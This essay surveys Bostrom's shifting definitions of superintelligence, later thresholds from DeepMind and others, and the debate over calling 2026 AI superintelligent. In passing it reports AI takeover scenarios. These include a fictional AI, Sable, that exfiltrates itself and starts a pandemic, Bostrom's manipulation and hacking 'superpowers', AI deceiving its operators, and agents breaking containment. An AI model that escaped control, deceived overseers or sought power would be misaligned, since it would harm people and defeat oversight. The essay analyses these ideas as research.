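# Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and the dispute over applying the term to near-term AI

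## What Bostrom defined in 2014

A superintelligence is a mind that far outperforms humans at thinking. Such a mind need not be a computer, though most writing on the subject concerns artificial intelligence (AI). The usual reference point is Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about what might follow if machines overtook human intelligence and how people could prepare for it. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford University, judged the machines of the time far inferior to humans in general intelligence. AI has improved greatly since then, and people now disagree about whether the word fits systems already in use or expected within a few years, should be reserved for systems far beyond any human, or should be replaced by plain descriptions of what a system can do.

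Part of the trouble is that Bostrom defined the word several times, and the wordings set different bars.

### The earlier wordings

The idea of superintelligence is older than Bostrom's work. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) traces it to Alan Turing, who remarked in 1951 that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do, and to the mathematician I. J. Good, chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team. Good gave talks on the subject in 1962. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

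Good's argument depends on the word "all" in the definition. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beats everyone at all intellectual activities also beats everyone at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". If the definition had used "most" instead, the argument would have needed the extra premise that machine design is among the activities at which the machine excels.

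In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) used "superintelligence" to mean an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community, partly because they are not intellects and partly because they do worse than a single brain at many things, such as holding a real-time conversation. In a short piece for Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), Bostrom still compared superintelligence with the best human brains.

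The 2014 book has a looser sentence. Bostrom offers a definition there that he calls tentative: a superintelligence is "any intellect that greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans", and the advantage has to hold "in virtually all domains of interest". An endnote describes this as very similar to Good's definition, which is fair as to the general idea, but several details had moved:

- "Smarter" became "cognitive performance", which is about what a system achieves and less about what it is like inside.
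- "The best human brains" became "humans".
- The list of required fields disappeared, and wisdom went with it. Elsewhere in the book Bostrom says outright that a society could be collectively superintelligent and still get a few of the most important things wrong, for instance by neglecting a risk that destroys it.
- Organisations were no longer shut out on principle. Bostrom now treats firms, academic communities and even humankind as collective intelligences, ones that happen to fall well short of the threshold.

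### The definition clause by clause

The phrase "any intellect" is the most permissive part of the definition. Good had written about machines, but Bostrom's phrase also covers a brain improved by genetics or drugs, a person joined to a computer, a network of people, and a whole brain emulation (software made by scanning a particular brain and reproducing its computational structure). Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, is a superintelligence that is an AI. Bostrom takes no position on how anyone would build a superintelligence or whether it would be conscious. He grants that consciousness might matter a great deal for moral questions, but in the book he is interested in causes and effects. So even a good argument that machines merely imitate understanding doesn't count against calling one superintelligent in this sense.

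The phrase leaves it unclear where one intellect ends. Suppose a thousand copies of a program divide up a job, check one another's work and use outside tools. An observer who assessed one copy could easily reach a different answer from one who assessed the whole system. The whole system could qualify under Bostrom's category of collective superintelligence, described below.

Because the definition says "greatly exceeds", a system only slightly better than people at everything would not qualify. Bostrom doesn't quantify "greatly" or say whether it refers to accuracy, speed, cost or the difficulty of the problems solved. He comes closest to a figure when discussing speed, where "much faster" means something like several orders of magnitude (factors of ten), though he leaves the reader to interpret the phrase sensibly. Later in the book he suggests that a superintelligent AI may be to an average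 human roughly what the human is to a beetle or a worm, but this is a guess about where machines could end up, and the definition doesn't require a gap that large.

The 2014 definition is vaguest in its use of "humans", because it doesn't say which humans. Whether a system counts as superintelligent can depend on whom it is compared with. A program could work at the level of a good specialist in every field, as a competent oncologist, tax lawyer, structural engineer and translator all at once. It would greatly outperform the average person in virtually all domains, and so meet the definition by that standard. But it would not qualify if compared with the leading specialist in each field, because it would be only level with them or slightly behind.

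Bostrom answers this thirty pages later, in Chapter 3, where he says he uses "superintelligence" for intellects that "greatly outperform the best current human minds" in "many very general cognitive domains". This restores the comparison with the best human minds from his 1998 definition. No one is the best at everything, so the natural reading is that the system is compared with the top people in each field. Bostrom does this in his own example, where he compares a superintelligence in engineering with the best minds in engineering. Because he specifies "current" minds, the standard would not rise if drugs or better schooling made people much cleverer.

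Under the chapter 3 wording, a system must outperform more capable people than under chapter 2, but in fewer domains: "many" very general ones rather than "virtually all". A system far above the best scientists, planners and programmers but hopeless at a few other broad kinds of thinking would have a decent claim under chapter 3 and a poor one under chapter 2. The imaginary all-round specialist would have a better claim under chapter 2. Anyone who quotes only one of the two sentences is therefore choosing a test, whether or not they notice. Bostrom concedes that the restated version is "still quite vague".

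In chapter 4, Bostrom uses two further comparators to discuss how quickly machines might pass from human level to something far higher. His "human baseline" is a representative adult with the information sources and technical aids available in developed countries, held fixed at about 2014. His "civilization baseline" is the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, and "strong superintelligence" means a level vastly above it. Reaching that level requires much more than beating the best individual in each field. It isn't part of his definition of superintelligence, but the two standards are easy to confuse.

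"Virtually all domains of interest" requires breadth, but "virtually" allows for exceptions. In an endnote, Bostrom says that a very fast system that could do everything a human can except dance a mazurka would still qualify as a speed superintelligence, because he is interested in core cognitive abilities with economic or strategic significance. He doesn't list the domains or say how to divide them, which can change how a system is judged. A system that is superb at proofs but poor at choosing which questions to ask has a mixed result if mathematics is one domain, but a clear win and a clear loss if those skills are separate domains. The exception also weakens the link to Good. A system that surpassed people at virtually everything might, as far as the wording goes, be mediocre at designing AI, and Bostrom has to argue separately that an AI's improvement of itself could become explosive.

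### Why a chess program does not count

Bostrom says the chess program Deep Fritz does not meet the definition, however well it plays, because it lacks breadth and is "only smart within the narrow domain of chess".

Bostrom recounts that experts in the late 1950s thought a successful chess machine would have reached the core of human intellect. Playing at grandmaster level seemed to require abstract concepts, flexible plans and perhaps a model of the opponent's mind. A special-purpose algorithm on a fast processor turned out to be enough, and that algorithm was useless for anything else. A superhuman result in one field was therefore weaker evidence of general ability than people had assumed.

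AI of this kind is called narrow. Its opposite is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which performs at roughly human level across most cognitive tasks. Bostrom describes machines that match humans in general intelligence as having common sense and an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across a wide range of natural and abstract domains. He judged that essentially every system in use when he wrote was narrow. AGI and superintelligence both require broad ability, but only superintelligence has to exceed human performance.

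Authors differ on exactly which level that is. The notes for the first session of a *Superintelligence Reading Group*, which worked through the book online after it came out, list several open questions. One is whether the machine must match people at anything they can be paid for or only at mental tasks, and another is whether daydreaming counts. A third is whether AI would be at human level if it replaced almost all workers because it was cheap, while often doing a worse job. According to the notes, machines have already displaced most people from farming, the work they once did, so a tractor might pass a crude test based on replacing workers.

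Bostrom uses "domain-specific superintelligence" for a system that is far above humans in only one field, and he labels each kind by its field. An "engineering superintelligence", for example, would vastly outperform the best current human minds at engineering and might do nothing else. He thinks some kinds could be important. Without a qualifier, he uses "superintelligence" to mean a superhuman level of general intelligence. This convention is useful because it lets someone describe a spectacular result in, say, mathematics without implying anything about the system's other abilities.

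### Three forms

Chapter 3 goes on to separate three ways in which a system could be superintelligent.

A speed superintelligence can do whatever a human mind can do, only far faster. Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The thesis estimate is reasonable, since a five-hour afternoon at that speed amounts to 50,000 hours, or nearly six years, of nonstop thinking. At a million times human speed, one working day would amount to most of a millennium. The definition requires only that the system be faster than "a human intellect", so a fast copy of an ordinary mind would fit the wording, although it is less obvious that it would beat the best physicists at physics.

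A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any existing cognitive system. The standard of comparison is most demanding for this form, because existing systems include large organisations and arguably humanity itself, so a 50% rise in world population would fall far short. Bostrom gives the example of MegaEarth, an imaginary planet with present-day communications and a million times as many people as Earth. If a scientist as great as Newton or Einstein appears once in every ten billion people, MegaEarth's seven quadrillion inhabitants include 700,000 of them. MegaEarth would presumably not have counted as a superintelligence under the 1998 definition, for the same reason that the scientific community did not.

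Early readers disputed the MegaEarth example. In the comments on *Superintelligence 5*, the reading group's session on this chapter, one participant argued that adding people doesn't produce proportionally more genius-level results. By that participant's own count, from four lists of significant advances, advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. The participant attributed this to a bottleneck in how a community recognises and spreads good work. Another commenter, apparently an experimental physicist, replied that the easy discoveries had already been made. Early experiments on graphene needed a few wires and a substrate, but publishable ones some years later were far harder to carry out. Both explanations fit the falling ratio, and the informal count can't decide between them. Either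 way, the objection applies to MegaEarth as an illustration and not to the definition, which a crowd would meet only if it performed well enough.

A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". This is the hardest form to picture because nobody has encountered a mind smarter than the smartest humans, so Bostrom compares humans with other animals. Elephants and whales probably have brains with more computing power than human brains, and some chimpanzees have had extensive training from humans, yet none of these animals has complex structured language or makes human-like long-term plans. Particular features of the human brain seem to account for these abilities. A quality superintelligence would be at least as far above people as people are above elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees, perhaps because it had a mental faculty that gave it as large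 an advantage as language gave humans.

Bostrom holds that the three forms have the same indirect reach, because any of them could in time develop the technology to create the others. Their direct reach, meaning what each can do as it stands, differs. Speed helps most with long chains of steps that must be done in order, and numbers help most with work that splits into parts people can do and check separately. Some problems may be solvable only with higher-quality intelligence, just as, in Bostrom's example, an office building full of hacks might never produce *In Search of Lost Time*.

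### Six superpowers

Bostrom's definition does not include a way to recognise a superintelligence, and he doubted that an IQ score would help. If someone established that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, he writes, "we would have no idea of what such an AI could actually do." IQ is informative about people because researchers know how it correlates with their performance at school and work. A machine could reach an extremely high score using tricks specific to IQ questions and still have less general intelligence than an ordinary adult.

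In chapter 6, Bostrom lists six tasks and says that a system has the corresponding "superpower" if it sufficiently excels at one of them.

| Superpower | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Programming AI, research on enhancing cognition, improving how groups arrive at knowledge |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting and setting priorities in pursuit of distant goals |
| Social manipulation | Modelling people's psychology, rhetoric, persuasion |
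| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws in computer systems |
| Technology research | Designing and modelling advanced technologies, such as biotechnology, and the routes to developing them |
| Economic productivity | The various skills behind economically productive intellectual work |

A "full-blown superintelligence" would have all six superpowers. Bostrom is unsure whether a system could have only some of them for long. He can imagine a collective superintelligence with the economic superpower but no great skill at strategy, or a specialised engineering AI that excels at technology research but lacks skills elsewhere. But he suspects that serious engineering draws on a broad range of abilities, such as understanding what a client wants and coping with unexpected faults, so such an AI might not work.

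The list is easier to apply than "virtually all domains of interest", since an evaluator can at least test a system on a hacking task. But it can't replace the definition, because Bostrom chose its six items for their strategic relevance, in a chapter about whether a superintelligence that wanted to take control of the world could do so. Medicine, teaching, law and the arts are covered only as part of economic productivity. Like "greatly exceeds", the phrase "sufficiently excels" also sets no threshold.

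### What the experts were asked

While preparing the book, Bostrom helped run a survey of expert opinion that used yet another test for superintelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the results of this short questionnaire, which was sent in 2012 and 2013 to four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in AGI conferences, members of the Greek association for AI, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people invited, 170 replied.

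Respondents to the questionnaire first estimated when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. This is called high-level machine intelligence in the paper and human-level in the book. Bostrom gives the combined medians as a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Respondents then estimated how likely it was that, within two years and within thirty years of such machines existing, machine intelligence would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answers were 10% for two years and 75% for thirty, but 5% and 50% among the most-cited authors. Bostrom thought a quick transition more likely than the respondents did.

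This test is plainer than the book's definition and takes less philosophy to debate, because professions are familiar and "every human" specifies who the machine is compared with. It also requires much less breadth. A machine could be useless in a large minority of professions and still pass, which "virtually all domains of interest" would hardly permit. Müller and Bostrom nonetheless use the broader term in the abstract, writing that experts expect systems to "move on to superintelligence in less than 30 years". "Expect" is too strong for the most-cited researchers, whose median estimate was an even chance.

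The sample is another reason for caution. People from the AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and attendees presumably take the prospect more seriously than most people do. Müller and Bostrom recognized the risk of hearing only from people who were interested, and in their invitation letter they urged people to respond "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise futile or misguided. They also wrote that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book and gave its title, so recipients saw the word "superintelligence" before they reached a question about professions.

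## The case for reserving the word for systems far beyond humans

Bostrom set several thresholds for superintelligence, and a system that is merely useful, or better than people at a few things, meets none of them. Some researchers want to reserve the word for systems far beyond humans. They argue that a mind able to outthink everyone poses different dangers from a clever tool and calls for different plans. People therefore need a name for such a mind, and "superintelligence" would no longer distinguish it if the word were also used for lesser systems.

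Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, depend on the narrow sense more than most. In the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "it" is superintelligence. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, notes that the two were not worried about any AI system that existed when they wrote. If "it" meant a chatbot, the title would be false, because many companies have built one. Their critics need the narrow sense equally, since otherwise they would be denying a claim that nobody made. The book also proposes a treaty against research that could lead to superintelligence, which would cover research on spam filters if the word applied to all AI.

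*Book Review*, an online essay that mostly agrees with them, argues that people can probably cope with whatever AI does unless it leads to "the real thing that is smarter than we are".

In September 2026 President Trump proposed calling AI "super intelligence" in US government documents. Vinay Patel objected in *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (Tech Times UK, 2026) that the term already describes hypothetical machines that exceed human capabilities across broad tasks.

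The history of "AGI" suggests that giving up the word "superintelligence" and coining another wouldn't help for long. *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), reviews nine prominent definitions of AGI or something close to it. The chatbots of mid-2023 already met one of them, while another required machines that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares avoid "AGI" altogether because people disagree so much about what it means. A replacement for "superintelligence" would presumably drift too, as soon as people found it attractive. People who want to reserve the word already have a version of this problem, because they disagree about how capable a system must be to qualify.

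### Why planners want two words

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, need separate terms for AGI and superintelligence to pose the main question of *From AGI to ASI*. They ask whether AI will keep improving after it reaches roughly human level, through larger models, new algorithms, big groups of cooperating systems, or AI that does AI research. They also suspect that society faces a series of upheavals rather than a single one when AGI arrives. A planner who treated AGI and superintelligence as one stage might prepare only for AGI.

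The risks also differ by level of ability. Morris and colleagues rank systems by how they compare with skilled adults, and they expect mass job losses to become a concern at "Expert AGI", where a system does at least as well as 90% of those adults on most cognitive tasks. Below that level, they think the risks come mainly from what people do with AI. They place many of the worries about human extinction at the top two levels, where a system that outperforms its operators might deceive them. This supports keeping high levels distinct from low ones, but it doesn't limit the danger to superintelligence, because their second-highest level is a lesser grade of AGI.

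*Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues for "closing the gates" to both AGI and superintelligence, distinguishes superintelligence from weak, partial and full AGI. It describes superintelligence as, at minimum, a large number of AGIs, each much more capable than the top human expert, running at 100 times human speed and coordinating extremely well. The essay proposes stopping before that point, so a person can reserve the word for systems far beyond humans and still want governments to act well before anyone builds them.

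### DeepMind's threshold

Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to far exceed that level on many tasks, because current models already do but lack breadth. They define an ASI as a system with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and activity, where "superhuman" means better than a large, well-coordinated group of experts. This ideal group can draw on the whole human population and be whatever size suits the task, so if a lone genius would do better than a committee, the AI has to outperform the genius.

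This rules out AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, because each is superhuman in only one domain. Genewein and colleagues take their idea of general intelligence from a formal score that averages performance over all computable tasks, so excelling at one task adds little to the score. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* also points out that a basic calculator would qualify if exceeding humans at something were enough.

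Genewein and colleagues compare ASI with groups of people because a single ASI might consist of millions of copies working in parallel, and it would be hard to say whether that was one mind or many. Bostrom's phrase "any intellect" leaves the same question open. Genewein and colleagues don't answer it, but they set the bar high enough that the answer shouldn't matter much.

The paper then quantifies this standard. The AI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and cultural artifacts (such as textbooks) available in 2010. It must also finish in a tenth of the time or less. With 20,000 experts, for example, the AI would have at most a year to outperform 200,000 person-years of work. The summary at the end of the paper is looser, with "thousands" of experts and an unspecified number of years, so the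 figures are probably best read as a rough scale.

The 2010 date keeps "better than humans" from becoming a harder test every year as improved tools and education let people get more done. Without it, people could in the extreme case match any machine by building an ASI and giving it the problem, so no system could ever count as superhuman. Experts limited to 2010 technology could not build an ASI in ten years. The actual field of AI started from that technology in 2010 and had certainly not built one by 2020.

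However, fixing the date at 2010 favors newer systems, because a system trained in 2026 can draw on sixteen years of published work that the imaginary experts have never seen. In gene editing, for example, part of its lead would come from other people's discoveries. The comparison is fairest in fields that have changed little since 2010.

Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is an ASI when it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of humans. They decided against it partly because it would set a higher bar, perhaps a much higher one if people could keep contributing with the help of ever better AI. They also thought it encouraged the mistaken idea that people would no longer be needed. Even if people could add no cognitive work to an ASI, it would still take people to use it for things they find worthwhile,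 for example by deciding which proofs are worth having even if they couldn't improve them.

### Individuals, groups and humanity

The top level in Morris and colleagues' scheme is also ASI, but they measure it against individuals. Their Level 5, "Superhuman", means outperforming 100% of humans, and a general system at that level does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, better than any person can. They compare the system on each skill only with adults who have that skill, so it gets no credit for writing better English than people who don't speak English. A narrow lead over the best person is enough, which makes this test easier in one respect than Bostrom's "greatly exceeds".

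Classifying systems isn't straightforward even when they are compared with individual humans. Morris and colleagues put AlphaFold at Level 5 among narrow systems but AlphaGo only at Level 4, while Genewein and colleagues call both superhuman in their domains. Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe co-wrote both papers.

Yudkowsky and Soares define superintelligence in more than one way. In the passages that *Book Review* quotes, an AI becomes an ASI once it "exceeds every human at almost every mental task". Later in the book, a superintelligence is "much more capable than any human" at almost every sort of prediction and steering, where steering means bringing about a chosen outcome. This second definition exempts problems where human performance leaves little room for improvement. The exemption is a sensible repair to definitions like Bostrom's, because a careful person already plays noughts and crosses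 perfectly and no machine can play better. But Yudkowsky and Soares also describe the machines that worry them as "smarter than humanity collectively", which is a much stricter standard than beating each human separately.

It matters a great deal whether a system is compared with one person or with a large organization. Suppose an AI system is far better than the best person in the world at any job one person could finish in a month, such as diagnosing a patient, writing a contract or proving a lemma. On long projects, though, its copies lose track of each other's decisions. If asked to design a new airliner, it produces a worse design than 20,000 engineers would have produced in ten years with 2010 tools, and the same is true of most projects of that size.

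| Definition | Compared with | Does the imaginary system pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, chapter 3 | The best current human minds | Yes |
| Morris and colleagues, Level 5 | Every individual with the relevant skill | Yes |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, "every human" | Every individual | Yes |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, "humanity collectively" | Everyone together | No |
| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | No |

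The airliner doesn't hurt the system under the individual tests, since no single engineer could design a whole airliner either.

### Is it a difference in kind?

Yudkowsky and Soares think safety work changes when AI becomes capable enough for its failures to kill everyone. They argue that people can safely test only AIs whose failures can't do this, and that methods that work on those AIs may not work on the first one whose failures can. They compare relying on those methods to trusting that a spacecraft will survive near Mars because it passed tests on Earth.

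Kraus objects that they don't clearly explain why they expect such a clean break. Perhaps they assume that machine intelligence will increase suddenly once it crosses a threshold, as human intelligence pulled away from that of chimpanzees. If it increases gradually instead, developers could use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, and there might be no single point at which the old methods stop working.

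The book itself makes the boundary harder to place. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they don't know how capable an AI would have to be to start a chain of improvements that ends in superintelligence. It might have to be smarter than a human, or many less intelligent AIs running for a long time might be enough. In their fictional scenario, an AI named Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was unsolved when they wrote, as soon as its training ends. It steals a copy of itself and starts a pandemic before it becomes a true superintelligence, so a government that waited for superintelligence before acting would have been too late.

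Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum, so they say they need only a significant gap between AGI and ASI, not an exact threshold. A large enough difference of degree can still change what people have to do. Experts can check AI's work while it is below their level, but once it is well above them, they can't, or can't do it quickly enough to be useful. This is true wherever one draws the line. That seems a stronger defence of reserving the word than one based on a sudden jump. A weakness is that experts may lose the ability to check AI in some fields years before others, and a single word for the whole system doesn't identify those fields.

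### A higher bar than Bostrom's

Neither wording of Bostrom's general definition requires a system to outdo a large corporation, so anyone who denies that a system is superintelligent on that ground is using a different definition. Only his collective form has to beat organisations, and a system can qualify through speed or quality instead. The airliner designer above would probably count as superintelligent in Bostrom's sense but not in DeepMind's.

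A defender can answer that AI systems increasingly run as groups, so it is natural to compare them with other groups, as Bostrom did for the collective form of superintelligence. That justifies DeepMind's comparator for studying what AI might become, but others don't have to adopt it, and Genewein and colleagues don't say they must. They call their usage informal and grant that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence too.

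### Recognising it in time

A more awkward problem is that people might not realise a system had met the definition until afterwards. Genewein and colleagues raise this themselves, writing that nobody given an ASI would recognise it from mundane tasks and that no existing benchmark measures general ability beyond the human level.

They acknowledge that their own numerical threshold does not help as a test. A fair trial would need the experts as well as the AI. Employing 20,000 experts for ten years at $100,000 each per year would cost $20 billion for one problem, and the definition covers virtually all tasks. The experts would also have to forget everything learned since 2010. Even ordinary comparisons are scarce. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) finds that existing efforts to track AI lack robust comparisons with human performance.

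Levels based on individuals are only somewhat easier to apply. Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks a general system must pass, and say only that the required share will be very high and probably below 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) says their levels make it harder to move the goalposts, but that the link between human percentiles and levels needs further specification. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 that the scheme treats generality as all or nothing, and proposed five degrees of it. For example, a system that beats everyone at a third of cognitive tasks is hardly narrow, but it isn't generally superhuman.

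*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) turns a high bar into an explicit calculation. It divides tasks into families and compares the AI with groups of experts who work under the same constraints. In simplified notation, the score for a family is

$$m = \frac{q_A - q_H}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

where $q_A$ and $q_H$ are the average quality of the AI's work and the experts' work, $s$ is the standard deviation of the gap between them from task to task, and $n$ is the number of tasks. A score of about 2 counts as a win. A superintelligence has to win across all the families tested, and its self-improvement has to keep accelerating.

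An evaluator could at least run this test. But a high score shows only that the AI's lead is unlikely to be luck, not that the lead is large. If the gap typically varies by 10 points from task to task, an AI needs an average lead of 5 points to score 2 on a family of 16 tasks, but only half a point on a family of 1,600. A test for "greatly exceeds" therefore also needs to set a minimum size for the lead.

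Genewein and colleagues suggest some ways to measure systems that surpass human experts. AIs could compete against one another, as chess engines do, or one AI could write tests to tell others apart. Researchers could also measure how well a system compresses many kinds of data, or look at indirect signs such as economic productivity. A contest between AIs would show which was stronger, but not whether either had surpassed 20,000 experts. It might be easier to judge that from the historical record than from a trial. If a system quickly settled many problems that whole fields had worked on for a decade, in largely unrelated subjects, it would be hard to explain how it could fall short of DeepMind's description.

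Defenders of the high bar can also say that a definition doesn't have to serve as a warning, because people can plan for superintelligence without a way to detect it if they watch for something that comes earlier. Morris and colleagues lean towards including dangerous abilities, such as deception and persuasion, in any benchmark for AGI, and evaluators could test for those long before they could tell whether a system outperformed a research field.

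## The case for applying the word to present or near-term AI

People who apply "superintelligence" to the AI of 2026, or to what they expect by 2029, can mean one of three things. Some mean that certain systems are superintelligent within particular fields. Others mean that present AI is superintelligent overall, though only in a weak or partial sense. Still others predict that full superintelligence, in something like Bostrom's sense, is a few years away.

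These claims need different evidence. A great proof shows that a system is good at mathematics, but not that it could run a hospital. A forecast about 2028 could come true even if no system of 2026 were superhuman at anything. Yet people easily move from one claim to another. On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". As Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, Wang was reacting to the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so a result in one field prompted a forecast about AI in general.

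Hardly anyone disputes that current AI is superhuman in particular fields. Genewein and colleagues, who set a very high standard for ASI, still write that current models are superhuman in many respects. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* gives the example of how much information a model can absorb. Bostrom's term "domain-specific superintelligence" already covers such cases. He asks only that the speaker name the field, and the dispute is over uses of "superintelligence" that don't.

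### Human-level reasoning with a computer's memory

In *Superintelligence is already here, today*, an early 2026 essay on Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith writes that AI "as it exists today, is already superintelligent". He argues that language models combine a roughly human command of language and concepts with the speed and memory computers already had. He says this lets an AI read a whole scientific literature in minutes and extract many of its main findings. It can also be an expert in every complex subject at once, while a person can be an expert in only one or two.

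This is a better argument than a list of superhuman scores because it explains why a calculator doesn't count as superintelligent. Calculators were always faster than people but couldn't decide what to calculate. In the 1970s, mathematicians proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map, by having a computer check more cases than any human could. But people had worked out, without the computer's help, that checking those cases would prove the theorem. Smith thinks language models can do enough of this kind of work to make a computer's speed more useful.

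Smith accepts that AI's abilities are uneven and replies that people's are too. Chimpanzees have better working memory than humans, he says, and his rabbit can tell sounds apart more finely than he can, but nobody concludes that humans aren't really intelligent. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands superiority at everything, which Bostrom's "virtually all" doesn't require. It is less convincing as a defence of present AI. People lose little by hearing less finely than a rabbit, but the abilities at which Smith thinks AI is only about level with humans include judgement, intuition and finding patterns in sparse data, which matter in most paid work.

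Smith suggests that humans may already perform such tasks nearly as well as possible, in which case it would be unreasonable to expect a machine to do much better. That may be true of recommending a film, but it is hard to believe of choosing a research programme or a medical treatment, where experts often disagree and some turn out to be badly wrong.

The AI that Smith describes closely resembles the imaginary all-round specialist. That specialist meets Bostrom's chapter 2 definition if "humans" means typical humans, but doesn't meet the chapter 3 definition. Smith's use of the term is therefore less odd than it sounds, if the AI really is at expert level in all those subjects.

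Several people who know the field better than Smith, and who took the results of 2026 very seriously, stopped short of his conclusion. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that "the wild prophecies have come true", referring to predicted warning signs such as AI agents breaking out of containment and AI solving famous mathematical problems. He recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues agreed that these signs would come before a superintelligence and would be the time to panic. He was fed up with sceptics who promise to reconsider once AI achieves some feat and then pick a new feat when it does.

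Yudkowsky's reaction to the Riemann proof was similar. In a post that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he compares the proof to a company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, so the material isn't immediately deadly, but the same process might soon produce some that is. He thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything that can be definitely tested, including improving AI.

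In their *Nature* piece *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) say the evidence is clear that it does. However, a person could accept that claim about human-level intelligence without thinking that any existing system greatly exceeds humans.

### A loose word and a clumsy one

One can also defend the weak sense without claiming that any system qualifies. Most of the AI people now want to discuss is somewhat general, somewhat superhuman and somewhat inclined to do what its makers intended, and people will want a short word for it. Anyone who insists that "superintelligence" must always mean something overwhelmingly strong will spend a lot of time correcting others, and probably won't change how they use the word. So, the argument goes, it is better to use the simple word loosely and give the strong concept a name too clumsy for casual conversation.

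One candidate term is "overwhelming superintelligence", meaning AI that can outthink humanity strategically. A precedent is "transformative AI", which the funder Open Philanthropy used for AI powerful enough to change society radically, by whatever means.

Some supporters of this proposal expect an overwhelming superintelligence to kill everyone unless its builders get its goals almost exactly right. They want a loose word partly because they also worry about "moderate superintelligence", where companies run a great many systems that are each a bit smarter than any person and each under careful control. No single system would be much of a threat, but the systems could stay useful for years while steering events to gain more and more power, and some might eventually help produce an overwhelming superintelligence.

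Opponents object that nobody used the word this way until very recently. People didn't call the chess computer Deep Blue a superintelligence when it beat the world champion in 1997, and Good's and Bostrom's definitions all require breadth. This history is correct, but it doesn't fully answer the proposal, which is a prediction about how people will use the word from now on. Events so far fit the prediction, since several large companies adopted "SI" as a name for ordinary AI in October 2026. But they did so just after the president ordered federal agencies to use the term, so this is weak evidence that the meaning would have changed without the order.

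Another reply is that researchers don't have to follow popular usage. Physicists have kept a strict meaning for "work" despite the word's everyday use. This is a good model for technical papers, where a definition can go on the first page. It helps less with a public warning or a proposed treaty, because most readers will assume the everyday meaning.

The most useful reply distinguishes an AI that is smarter than any human from one that is smarter than humanity as a whole. People might be able to control the first kind, since they would greatly outnumber it, could pool their knowledge and would own the computers it ran on. Those advantages wouldn't help much against the second. But whether an AI overwhelms people doesn't depend only on its intelligence. The same system might succeed against a world with poor computer security and fail against one that had prepared.

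For that reason some people prefer the term "takeover-capable AI", which describes the danger directly and doesn't imply that the system is superintelligent. Smith bets that the AI of early 2026 could already have defeated humans if it had permanent autonomy with long-term memory, highly capable robots, and full automation of everything needed to produce more AI. Humans took over the planet without being better than other animals at every mental task, and he sees no reason why an AI would need to be. But much of the AI's advantage in this scenario would come from his conditions, because an AI with its own robots and factories would have a great deal of industrial power whatever its intelligence.

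An AI that people could still control might be able to build one that they couldn't. The sensible precaution would be to deny the first AI the computing power and permission to do so, but this would be useless once the second existed. Describing both only as "superintelligent" leaves out the difference that a regulator would most need to know about.

Giving the strong concept its own name would also make older books, including the one by Yudkowsky and Soares, harder to understand, because newcomers would read "superintelligence" in the loose sense.

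### Expert level at everything

Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind allow for a weaker sense of "superintelligence", remarking that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably count too. They place such a system between their AGI and their ASI, but they don't name this intermediate level or argue for the point at length, because they don't need it for their discussion.

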